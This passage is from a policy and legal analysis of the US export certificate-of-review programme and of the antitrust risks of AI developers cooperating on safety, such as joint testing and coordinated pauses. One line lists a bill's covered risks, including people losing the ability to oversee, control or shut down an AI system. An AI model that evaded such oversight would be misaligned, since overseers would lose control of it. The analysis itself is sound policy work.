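Commerce concluded that companies with certificates accounted for about 7 to 9 percent of small and medium-sized firms' exports. That somewhat overstates their share, because the first row includes the exports of every covered company, and "the vast majority" of those companies, but not all, were small or medium-sized. A few big exporters could add a lot to the first row without adding to the second. The companies' share of all US exports was about 2 percent in 2002 and less in the other years.

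It is also unclear which exports Commerce counted. In its reply, Commerce described the figures as total exports by covered companies, while Sullivan called them exports "covered by a Certificate". An apple grower with a certificate for Mexico might also sell pears to Canada, and the pears would count only under the first description.

Neither version measures what the certificates achieved. If a company that already exports $50 million of almonds joins a certified group and keeps exporting $50 million, the total for certificates rises by $50 million even though American exports do not change. Commerce told the Commission that it was "virtually impossible" to work out what the companies would have exported without the programme.

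GAO's evidence from the 1980s suggests that existing trade made up much of the total. Most of the 24 firms that reported exports in 1986, or their members, had been exporting before they got a certificate. GAO had interviewed 23 holders for its earlier report. Thirteen gave a definite view of their trade, and only two of those had done as well as they expected. When GAO later went back to 18 of the 23, exports had risen over the past year at six, fallen at ten and stayed level at two. Most blamed the strong dollar, which made American goods expensive abroad, so these results do not show that the certificates were useless.

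The certified companies' yearly export totals did not follow the number of certificates. From 2002 to 2003 their exports fell by 21 percent, although the number of certificates rose and small and medium-sized firms as a whole exported 8 percent more. The fall could have happened because one large group left or one crop had a bad year.

A few holders have long accounted for most of the trade. In 1986 a single firm made a third of the $60 million in reported exports, and the top three made 69 percent. The other 21 averaged less than $1 million each. In a 1993 study cited by Levenstein and Suslow, William Nye found that more than 40 percent of certificate holders exported less than $50,000 in total. By 2001 total exports had reached $12.7 billion, an average of about $85 million per certificate. Large groups of established exporters must have joined in between, because small traders could not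 have produced that much growth.

Commerce's website now lists the exports as more than $20 billion a year. If that figure and the count of 2,000 companies are both current, the average company exports about $10 million a year, compared with $2 million in 2005. Inflation explains only part of such an increase, so the companies that remain are probably larger exporters.

### Traders, growers and trade associations

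Many certificates do not involve cooperation between competitors. Of the 62 that Commerce had issued by June 1986, 28 mainly concerned agreements among competitors, 32 mainly concerned agreements between an exporter and its suppliers or distributors, and two raised no antitrust issue.

Gate Group U.S.A., which sold graphic arts equipment abroad for American manufacturers, held one of the supplier certificates. The certificate allowed a manufacturer to promise to sell in certain countries only through Gate Group. Antitrust law usually treats such promises leniently, but a certificate could still help a small trader by bringing publicity or credibility. More than half of the holders that answered GAO's question said they had gained one or the other, and one official called the certificate a Commerce "seal of approval".

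Farm groups use certificates for closer cooperation. Northwest Fruit Exporters has used its certificate to plan a joint response to trade remedy cases, in which a foreign government considers extra duties on imports it thinks are unfairly cheap. Lawyers would worry about competitors discussing export prices to prepare a defence, but the certificate allows these discussions.

The California Almond Export Association has held a certificate since 27 December 1999. The International Trade Administration listed 24 members in August 2025, including large businesses such as Blue Diamond Growers and Wonderful Pistachios & Almonds.

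Trade associations outside farming also hold certificates. They have included associations of companies that make woodworking machinery, lawnmowers and water treatment equipment, as well as the Independent Film & Television Alliance, which represents film and television producers. The U.S. Shippers Association also holds one. Companies that ship goods can join such an association to negotiate lower freight rates. Sullivan thought such savings were the main business reason for competitors to export together.

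Waller concluded that the users were almost all small intermediaries and trade associations with a narrow range of products. The four chemical companies behind Chlor/Alkali Producers International were an exception. Leading AI developers would be too, since they are among the largest companies in their market. They would also be applying to restrict their own conduct to make their products safer, which none of these certificate holders did.

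### Tariff-rate quotas

A tariff-rate quota sets a low duty on a fixed amount of an imported product and a much higher duty on anything beyond that amount. The United States has negotiated such quotas for its exporters in several trade agreements. If the duty on rice were $20 a ton within the quota and $150 a ton beyond it, permission to ship a ton within the quota would be worth up to $130.

If American exporters decide among themselves who gets that permission, they are competitors dividing up a foreign market. The certificate protects them while an association allocates the permission, usually by taking bids under published rules that apply to everyone.

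When Commerce replied to the Commission, three certificates covered quotas of this kind:

- rice for the European Union, with more than 38,500 metric tons of milled and semi-milled rice and 7,500 of brown rice;
- high fructose corn syrup for Mexico, with 250,000 metric tons; and
- chicken leg quarters for Central America and the Dominican Republic, with more than 21,500 metric tons.

Commerce withheld the value of this trade because, with so few certificates, a reader could have worked out confidential sales figures. It said that without the certificates, the quotas and the exports under them "would be in jeopardy".

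This is a stronger claim than Commerce could make for other certificates, because the holder does a job that the trade agreement requires. But the lower duty comes from the agreement, and the rice would still arrive if the importing country allocated the quota itself, for instance by licensing its own importers. If so, the certificate's main effect is to let American exporters, rather than foreign importers, keep the value of the lower duty.

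### Staff and cost

In fiscal 1986, the Commerce office in charge of export trading companies had 17 authorised posts, 12 of them professional, and a budget of $746,000. It ran dozens of conferences, published a guidebook and a directory, and advised hundreds of firms. By December 2005, three part-time professionals and one full-time administrator ran the certificate programme, with help from the department's lawyers as needed.

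In 2018 the International Trade Administration estimated the yearly cost at $90,823 in salaries and $10,000 in other expenses. Its 2024 estimate was about $90,000 and $10,000, although prices had risen by about a quarter. The agency also expected the same number of applications, so it may have carried its old figures forward.

The drop from $746,000 to $100,000 overstates the cuts to certificate review, because the 1986 budget also paid for promoting trading companies under Title I. The 2024 figure also excludes the work of Commerce's lawyers and the Justice Department. Still, $100,000 pays for about one economist, who has to handle nine applications and 69 annual reports a year. One person may be enough when most applications add a grower or a fruit to an existing certificate. To review an agreement between AI developers, the office would have to hire or borrow people who understand how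 developers test their models.

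## Why so few firms applied

Waller (1992), in *The Failure of the Export Trading Company Program*, offered four explanations for why few firms applied for certificates: the rise of the dollar in the 1980s, the widening trade deficit, fear of disclosing confidential business information to the government, and the lack of a definitive precedent on how far a certificate protects its holder. Levenstein and Suslow quote this list without testing it.

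When GAO asked the Commerce Department in 1985 why so few firms had applied, officials cited concerns about disclosure and said that many firms had no antitrust problem to solve. GAO also interviewed 23 companies about their experience, but all of them had certificates. Nobody surveyed the firms that never applied, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

### The strong dollar

A firm that cannot export at a profit has little reason to pay for legal protection for its exports. Three of GAO's 23 companies blamed the strong dollar for their lack of export business, and five said it had hurt them severely. Many had turned to importing or were considering it. Only one said economic conditions had made no difference, and it sold a unique product.

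But applications did not pick up when the dollar fell steeply in the two years after its peak in early 1985. In Levenstein and Suslow's count, the number of certificates rose by 48 in the two years to 1985, when the dollar was strongest, and by 49 in the next four years. Some of the early applicants had probably been waiting for the programme to open, which would exaggerate the slowdown. But growth slowed further in the 1990s, to 28 certificates in ten years. The strong dollar can explain why certified firms exported so little in 1985, but not two more decades of low demand for certificates.

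The trade deficit explains even less, because it was partly a result of weak exports and was one of the reasons Congress passed the Act.

### Disclosure, precedent and foreign law

The International Trade Administration says a certificate requires "time, money and disclosure of confidential information". Commerce officials told GAO that companies wanted to know the benefits were worth it before they handed over proprietary data. The officials expected many others to apply once a few major companies had done so.

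Four major chemical companies did apply, for Chlor/Alkali Producers International, and traders sued over their certificate within a month. Few large companies followed. They may have feared disclosure, since large firms often have more information to keep from competitors than a group of apple growers does. Or they may have feared lawsuits, or not needed partners to export.

Firms that mainly disliked having officials examine their plans could have registered under the Webb-Pomerene Act, which involves no advance review. But the number of Webb-Pomerene associations fell by two-thirds between 1980 and 2003. This suggests that disclosure was not the main thing keeping exporters from working together, although the comparison is imperfect because registration also protects firms less than a certificate does.

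Exporters got part of the precedent they wanted in January 1987, when the Third Circuit restored the Chlor/Alkali certificate. The ruling did not settle how a court would treat a private suit against a certificate holder. The number of certificates rose by 9 in 1986, by 11 to 14 a year from 1987 to 1990, and by only 2 in 1991. The ruling and the weaker dollar may each have contributed a little to the faster growth after 1986.

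Foreign law became a bigger worry over time. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice rejected American exporters' argument that their Webb-Pomerene association made them immune, because American law allowed such associations but did not require them. The American Natural Soda Ash Corporation, another Webb-Pomerene association, fought competition authorities in the European Union, India, South Africa and Venezuela. It satisfied the European Commission only after reorganising as a shipping association, and according to Levenstein and Suslow it never convinced any authority that its efficiency benefits outweighed its potential market power.

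A certificate offers no more protection abroad than Webb-Pomerene registration does. But few countries enforced competition laws in the early 1980s, so foreign law is a better explanation for the stagnation of the 1990s than for the slow start.

### What exporters stood to gain

Competitors who export together can try to charge foreign customers more or to cut their own costs. Waller pointed out that the Act only lets an industry exploit abroad whatever market power it already has, and he expected few export associations to have enough to raise prices. For example, an American apple growers' group that raised its price in Taiwan would lose sales to growers in other countries.

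Industries with market power have trouble getting a certificate. Sullivan, Commerce's general counsel, said at the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Public Hearing* (2005) that large companies in highly concentrated markets would not pass the departments' review, and that certificates include a standard term against restricting output.

The remaining reason to cooperate is to save costs. In a 1992 study summarised by Levenstein and Suslow, the economist Andrew Dick found that 16 Webb-Pomerene associations raised export volumes by 15 percent and lowered prices by 7.6 percent on average. He found signs of harm to competition in only two industries. If certificate holders behave similarly, most are sharing freight, warehouses and market research. Antitrust law seldom condemns such arrangements, so the firms with the best commercial reasons to cooperate often have the least need for a certificate.

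GAO's evidence suggests that many exporters did not apply because they had no antitrust concerns. Most of the applications that Commerce returned as incomplete were withdrawn because the applicants had no antitrust issue. They either did not handle competing products or did not want to fix prices or divide markets. The director of a federation of more than 800 small exporting companies told GAO that most were so specialised and had such small market shares that antitrust did not concern them. Nineteen of the 23 certificate holders said they had antitrust concerns, but these firms had chosen to apply, so they do not represent exporters in general.

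Title II of the Act also fell short of expectations, for reasons that had little to do with antitrust. A Senate report had forecast that it would lead to up to $1 billion in bank investments and loans to trading companies by October 1987. Two years before that date, 40 bank-owned trading companies had authorised investment totalling about $84 million, most of it from a few very large banks. In a 1983 survey, 126 of 160 responding banks had no plans to form a trading company. *Export trading companies*, an article in the *Journal of Global Marketing*, found "unenthusiastic responses" to the Act from banks, smaller manufacturers and existing export managers.

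The Act's provisions for banks did not depend on the certificate, yet they also had disappointing results. This suggests that the certificate's design was not the main problem, although regulation also held the banks back and they faced the same strong dollar. One bank's trading company told GAO that many American firms did not look beyond the home market.

### The redundancy argument

The FTAIA gives exporters much of the same protection as a certificate without requiring them to apply. Critics argue that the two laws together leave the certificate serving very little purpose.

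| Venture's effect on US commerce | Position without a certificate | Can it get a certificate? | What the certificate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only remote | The FTAIA removes the federal claim | Yes | Protection from suits that should fail anyway |
| Uncertain | A court might find a direct and substantial effect | Often | Near-immunity from government suits, and weaker private claims |
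| Clear and serious | Ordinary antitrust liability | No | Nothing |

The certificate matters most in the middle row. Chlor/Alkali fell in that row because a plaintiff could plausibly have claimed that its exports raised American prices, but the departments could reasonably conclude that the venture was too small to do so.

Even in the top row, a certificate has some value as a deterrent, for two reasons. It blocks suits under state antitrust law, while the FTAIA amended only the Sherman Act and the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition. And a defendant that relies on the FTAIA may have to argue about the effects of its exports for years before a court dismisses the case.

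Jonathan Jacobson, an antitrust lawyer on the Antitrust Modernization Commission, doubted that this value justified the expense. He told Sullivan that getting a certificate cost about as much as a 1-in-200 chance of having to defend a lawsuit. If a baseless suit costs $2 million to defend, that chance costs an exporter $10,000 on average. Preparing an application takes 32 hours by the official estimate, which would cost $16,000 if a lawyer did the work at $500 an hour, and annual reports would add to that.

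The result changes if the suit might succeed. In the earlier example of a rival's suit, the venture's expected cost without a certificate was $11.6 million. Even a 1-in-200 chance of that suit carries an expected cost of $58,000, so an application would be worth its price. The figures are invented, but they fit GAO's interviews, in which firms with small market shares and no plans to fix prices saw no reason to apply.

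The number of exporters in the middle row depends on how clearly the courts have defined its limits. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign buyer cannot sue over price-fixing if the harm abroad is independent of any harm in the United States. Exporters replied that the FTAIA was still being litigated and that its scope would stay uncertain for years. The Commission later split on whether Congress should amend the FTAIA to rule out claims over purchases made abroad from foreign sellers.

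Redundancy and weak commercial motives together explain why so few firms applied better than anything on Waller's list, because they apply in every decade, not only the 1980s. They also limit what we can predict from the record about other uses of the procedure. For example, AI developers who agreed to restrict what they sell in the United States could not rely on the FTAIA.

### Export exemptions in Australia, Japan and Germany

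Levenstein and Suslow report that the use of export exemptions also fell steeply in three other countries. These declines are weak evidence that exporters generally lost interest for reasons unrelated to the American certificate, since the figures measure different things and governments changed the law in two of the three countries.

Japan had 180 export exemptions in force in 1973, 28 in 1992, 11 in 1995 and none in 1999. The government caused the last part of this decline. The Japanese Fair Trade Commission took a tougher line on exempted cartels in the early 1990s, and Japan repealed the export exemption, along with many others, in 1997. Most of the drop came earlier, while the exemption was still available, so demand may also have been falling.

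Germany's figures are 227 exemptions in 1972, 234 in 1996 and 36 in 1998, but the series probably mixes two different counts, so the sharp drop after 1996 may not be real. The two larger numbers come from a study of German cartels in general, while the 36 comes from an official report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The larger numbers cannot be export exemptions alone, because Levenstein and Suslow also report that only 130 exporters received exemptions between 1958 and 1999.

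Germany repealed its export exemption in 1999, partly to align its law with the European Union's. German competition law still did not cover agreements that affected only foreign markets. Exporters could therefore keep cooperating without notifying anyone, so the number of notified agreements fell to zero whether or not the cooperation stopped. Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland made similar changes in the 1990s.

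Australia kept its exemption, which makes it the best of the three comparisons. Exporters there get automatic immunity if they send the details of an agreement to the competition authority within 14 days of making it. They sent 69 notifications in 1975 and 4 in 2002. But these figures count new notifications each year, while the American figures count certificates in force. An agreement notified in 1975 could still have been running in 2002. Of the 234 notifications from 1974 to mid-2003, 113 came in the first three years, as one would expect if exporters first registered the agreements they already had.

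### Joint research and production ventures

Congress chose a simpler procedure for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, the partners send the Justice Department and the FTC a notification that names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The partners don't need either agency's approval. After notification, private plaintiffs can recover only single damages for conduct within its scope. Courts must also judge these ventures under the rule of reason, even if the partners never notify the agencies.

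| | Certificate of review | Research or production notification | Australian export notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to file | Before protection begins | Within 90 days of signing | Within 14 days of agreeing |
| Government approval | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Government suits | Almost entirely barred | Still possible | Barred for purely export terms |
| Private damages | Single | Single | None for purely export terms |

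The protection is weaker than a certificate's. The government can still sue, the conduct is not presumed lawful, and a defendant that wins recovers its legal costs only if the claim was baseless or brought in bad faith. The laws also exclude some conduct that a certificate can cover, such as agreements on the prices of products that the partners make separately.

Hundreds of ventures have filed notifications under the research law since 1984. An exact total is hard to give because the Antitrust Division publishes the notifications one at a time and a venture files again when its membership changes. A correction to InfoTEST International's notification, for example, appears in the Federal Register (1997). Commerce had issued about 190 certificates by 2003, so the research law has clearly attracted more users, but how many more is uncertain.

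The simpler procedure probably explains some of the difference. Research partners can sign first and file afterwards, do not have to report market shares, and cannot be refused. But they also have more reason to file. Joint research usually affects the home market, where the FTAIA offers no protection, and companies in many industries want to share research costs regardless of the dollar's exchange rate.

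Australia's export exemption partly separates these influences, because its procedure is easy and it covers the same subject as the American certificate. Exporters filed 234 notifications, a lot for a much smaller economy, which suggests that ease of filing matters. Yet after the first three years they filed only about four or five a year. An easy procedure may lead firms to register agreements they already want, but it does not give them a reason to make new ones.

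### The debate of 2005

In 2005, the Antitrust Modernization Commission considered whether Congress should keep the export exemptions. The Joint Export Trade Alliance, a coalition that included many of their users, wrote *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005) to defend them. The Alliance cited volume discounts on freight, shared market research and the pooling of risks such as non-payment by customers, but thought legal certainty was arguably the most important benefit.

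The alliance counted 79 certificate holders, 30 of them in agriculture and food, and Sullivan confirmed "roughly 80" at the hearing in December. These counts are about half of Levenstein and Suslow's total for 2003, so that total must include many certificates that holders had given up. The number of holders has probably declined slowly since 2005 rather than fallen by half.

Defenders of the programme preferred to count companies rather than certificates. Sullivan told the Commission that certificates covered about 3,000 companies, while the alliance, citing Commerce, put the number at more than 5,000. With about 80 certificates, the average was about 38 to 63 companies each. The programme looks less neglected on this measure, since a grower who joins an existing group does not need to apply. Sullivan also stressed that the programme cost little to run.

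The alliance claimed that very little joint exporting would happen without the exemptions, but also that the exemptions shelter no conduct that would otherwise be illegal. Critics thought the second claim undermined the first. Debra Valentine, a commissioner and former federal antitrust enforcer, called the programme "a very wonderful program that is absolutely not needed at all" and suggested that exporters needed advice on foreign antitrust law instead. Another commissioner, Donald Kempf, told Sullivan that Commerce's arguments for the programme had convinced him it was unnecessary, and its opponents' arguments had convinced him it was harmless.

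Defenders answered that a lawsuit can ruin a small firm even if the firm would eventually win. Sullivan made this point when Jacobson asked why every American company should not have the same protection from baseless suits. The danger is real, since the soda ash exporters in *International Raw Materials v. Stauffer Chemical* were in court over loading charges from at least 1989 until 1993, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But Jacobson's question is still a good one, because exporters are not the only small firms that face such suits.

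Evidence that the programme had increased exports would have strengthened its defence. The alliance put certified firms' 2003 exports at about $15 billion, well above the figure Commerce later gave the Commission. When Bobby Burchfield, a commissioner more sympathetic to the programme, asked how much it had increased exports, Commerce could not say.

The two sides also disagreed about the programme's effect on diplomacy. Valentine noted that the Justice Department regularly asks foreign governments to help prosecute cartels that harm Americans, which is awkward for a country that protects its own exporters' agreements. Mexico had asked the United States to repeal both export laws during the North American Free Trade Agreement negotiations, and the United States refused. The alliance replied that nobody could name an American objective the laws had frustrated, and Sullivan knew of no foreign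 complaints. The alliance also argued that public certificates are better than the unregistered exemptions in most other countries. Levenstein and Suslow agree that such exemptions may be worse, but would prefer countries to regulate export cartels together.

Abbott (2005), speaking for the FTC's staff in *Statutory Immunities and Exemptions*, took no position on the certificate itself but argued that anyone who wants an exemption should have to show, at the start and at regular intervals, that it benefits consumers. The alliance, by contrast, wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who proposed repeal. Abbott had criticised the Act in 1982 as a Justice Department lawyer, and in 2005 argued more broadly that modern antitrust law already permits efficient cooperation, so even useful conduct may not need an exemption.

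The Antitrust Modernization Commission largely sided with Abbott. In its *AMC Final Report* of April 2007, it identified thirty statutory immunities and was sceptical of "many, if not most or all" of them. It said Congress should grant an immunity only on compelling evidence that competition cannot achieve an important social goal that outweighs consumer welfare, or that a market failure clearly requires regulation. It also said any immunity should be as narrow as possible and should expire unless Congress renews it after the FTC reports on its effects.

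The Commission did not specifically recommend repealing the 1982 Act. Four of its twelve members called for repealing it and three other exemptions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran Commission Urges* (2007). A formal recommendation needed seven members, according to Garza and Yarowsky's *Joint Written Statement* to Congress (2007). One member, John Shenefield, said repeal "should not be delayed". He had dealt with exporters' complaints about antitrust law as head of the Antitrust Division under President Carter, and told Congress in 1981 that it was "an article of orthodoxy" among businesses that antitrust law harmed exports. Congress has since left Title III in force, with no expiry date.

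## The antitrust risk of AI safety agreements and the bills to reduce it

Cooperation on safety between AI developers can range from warning each other about an attack to halting work on a model together. Their antitrust risk depends mainly on whether an agreement limits what they sell.

| Agreement | How it might harm competition | Probable treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Companies learn each other's prices or product plans | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
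| Testing each other's models | Testers learn what a rival is about to release | Rule of reason; probably lawful, but less certain for unreleased models |
| Common safety standards | Large companies write rules that small rivals cannot meet | Rule of reason; depends on who wrote the standard and how binding it is |
| Joint limits on training or release | Customers get fewer or weaker models | Possibly illegal per se, and hard to defend even under the rule of reason |

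### From shared warnings to joint pauses

Developers might warn each other about threats such as distillation, in which another company trains its own model on the answers of a developer's model and so cheaply copies much of its ability. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says developers could detect distillation by comparing suspicious accounts, network origins and patterns of use. Its authors' institute advised the sponsors of the main bill on this subject. Such data reveal little about prices or product plans, but if the developers then agree to cut off the same customer, that customer could call the agreement a boycott.

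Joint testing raises a different worry because a developer that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival will soon sell, and may compete less hard as a result. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks it possible, "and perhaps likely", that courts would uphold most safety cooperation of this sort. The 1984 joint research law might also help, but it guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or performing a contract, so it may not protect two engineers who share findings informally.

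Companies have misused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court let stand an antitrust verdict for a maker of plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep the plastic product out of the electrical code. Leading AI developers could similarly agree on tests that small companies cannot afford to run. A 2004 law guarantees the rule of reason for organisations that develop standards, but not for the companies that take part in them.

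A joint limit on training or release is the hardest agreement to defend, because courts ordinarily treat agreements to restrict output as illegal per se. Felstead applies this rule to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when one model fails, its developer and the others all pause similar work until they have taken adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

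- If each developer pauses voluntarily, without any understanding between them, there is no agreement for section 1 of the Sherman Act to reach.
- If they sign a contract to pause, they run a considerable risk of per se treatment.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, a failed test at one company still stops work at another. An independent auditor and objective tests would give them some argument for the rule of reason.
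- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

The argument for the rule of reason draws on a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. The Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams cannot sell a game without agreeing on some restraints. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a pause, since each developer can sell a model without its rivals' help. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

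Safety is also difficult to use as a defence under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an unnamed antitrust expert who thinks this decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Developers could still argue that a pause helps competition by improving their products, but they could not rely on the argument that it makes the world safer.

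Even a modest agreement could run into this problem. According to Just Security, a recent executive order calls for developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Suppose three developers would each allow 90 days, but only if the others did the same. Each could lawfully wait 90 days on its own, but if they agree to wait, they keep three products off the market for an extra 60 days, and a plaintiff could call that a restriction on output.

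### Evidence that the risk deters cooperation

AI developers have said for years that antitrust law hinders their cooperation on safety. In a 2024 submission to a US agency, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law already permits. The same year, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would not let ordinary employees of rival companies cooperate much. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record meetings. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and companies that want an exemption have a reason to emphasise their fear of antitrust liability.

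The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made the members cautious about even discussing ways to spot distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. Most of the other accounts don't identify a particular discussion that was prevented. His testimony fits the law fairly well, since comparing signs of an attack is legally safer than agreeing on a joint response.

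The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is weaker evidence that antitrust risk limits cooperation. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already open to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models. That is a guess, and companies have other reasons to keep an unreleased product away from their main competitor. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hold cooperation back. An antitrust exemption would not remove either of them.

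### The case that existing law is enough

Events in September 2026 suggest that the largest developers will cooperate without an exemption. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Antitrust law had evidently not stopped these companies from talking, though it may have limited what they talked about.

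Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers are more useful for the arguments than as a measure of opinion.

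Other critics distrust the motives behind the request. Giving his personal opinion, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep new competitors out (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration took a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

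But a company can want an exemption for selfish reasons and still face a real legal risk without one. Four subscribers to AI services sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages for a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

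The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may well lose, because executives who publicly favour a slower pace have not necessarily agreed with each other to slow down, and without an agreement there is no violation. Still, the damages could be large. As a hypothetical example, if 10 million people each paid $20 a month and could prove that a six-month slowdown had reduced the value of the service by a tenth, their loss would be $120 million and the tripled award would be $360 million.

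The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Congress barred anyone from using a denied export certificate in this way, but that rule does not cover a request made in an essay, as Amodei's was.

### Guidance from the agencies

Companies had slightly more guidance before December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for ventures that the agencies presumed lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the leading AI developers, which are few and large. When the guidelines were withdrawn, these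 developers lost some general reassurance about how the agencies think, but probably not much protection.

Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026, when the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, several organisations, including the research institute RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged them to cover AI safety. So did Abbott, the former Justice Department and FTC lawyer who had been sceptical of the 1982 Act and of antitrust exemptions in general. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts were still calling for guidance. Some of them suggested business review letters, but these often take months.

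The agencies issued a similar policy statement in April 2014, announcing that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress exempted such sharing by statute 20 months later. A Just Security article argues that AI needs a statutory exemption too, because a policy statement does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

That objection matters more for some agreements than for others. A lawyer worried about sharing a list of suspicious accounts might need only a clear statement from the agencies, since few plaintiffs would have a reason to sue over the sharing. A developer that wants to join a pause needs protection from lawsuits by its own customers. Agency guidance can't provide that, and it could not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from filing.

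The White House accord of 29 September does not provide that protection either, because a voluntary accord cannot take away a subscriber's right to sue. President Trump, who called the accord "morally binding", signed it with executives of six technology companies, and the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company can do these things alone, so the promises carry little antitrust risk.

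### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. Its House companion, H.R. 9914, is the same proposal. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records the same title, date and stated purpose for it, and the four lead sponsors announced the two bills together in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Each bill went to its chamber's Judiciary Committee, according to the bill trackers PolicySoup (2026) and FastDemocracy (2026).

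Supporters had already tried to attach the idea to other legislation. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Representative Bob Latta, a sponsor of H.R. 9914, had also offered a version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have let companies exchange information and assistance to coordinate a delay. The July bill goes further by exempting the agreement to delay.

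The U.S. Senate text applies only to six "covered artificial intelligence security risks":

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or other dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or entities they control;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
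- autonomous improvement of AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above; and
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

An agreement to make chatbots safer for children, for example, would normally fall outside this list.

The exemption has two parts. The first lets companies share information or assistance about a covered risk without telling the government. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could send the notice and start the restriction on the same day. This is a self-executing exemption like the one in the Webb-Pomerene Act, with notice required for the more dangerous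 conduct. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes notice as required before "any coordinated action", which is broader than the bill's requirement.

Joint testing and drafting a common standard fit the first part fairly easily, but companies would have to notify the Justice Department of an agreement not to release models that fail the standard. A joint decision to cut off suspected distillers is harder to classify, because the sponsors excluded boycotts from the first part. Although stopping distillation is one of the bill's main purposes, the companies would probably have to treat the decision as a limit on the use of their models and notify the department.

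Google supports the bill. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it praised clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. It did not mention joint delays in that passage.

### What would stop abuse

A company that relies on the exemption must prove in court that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The sponsors define this as other purposes making up no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. The sponsors also excluded price-fixing, market division and exchanges of price or cost information, though this exclusion formally applies only to the first part.

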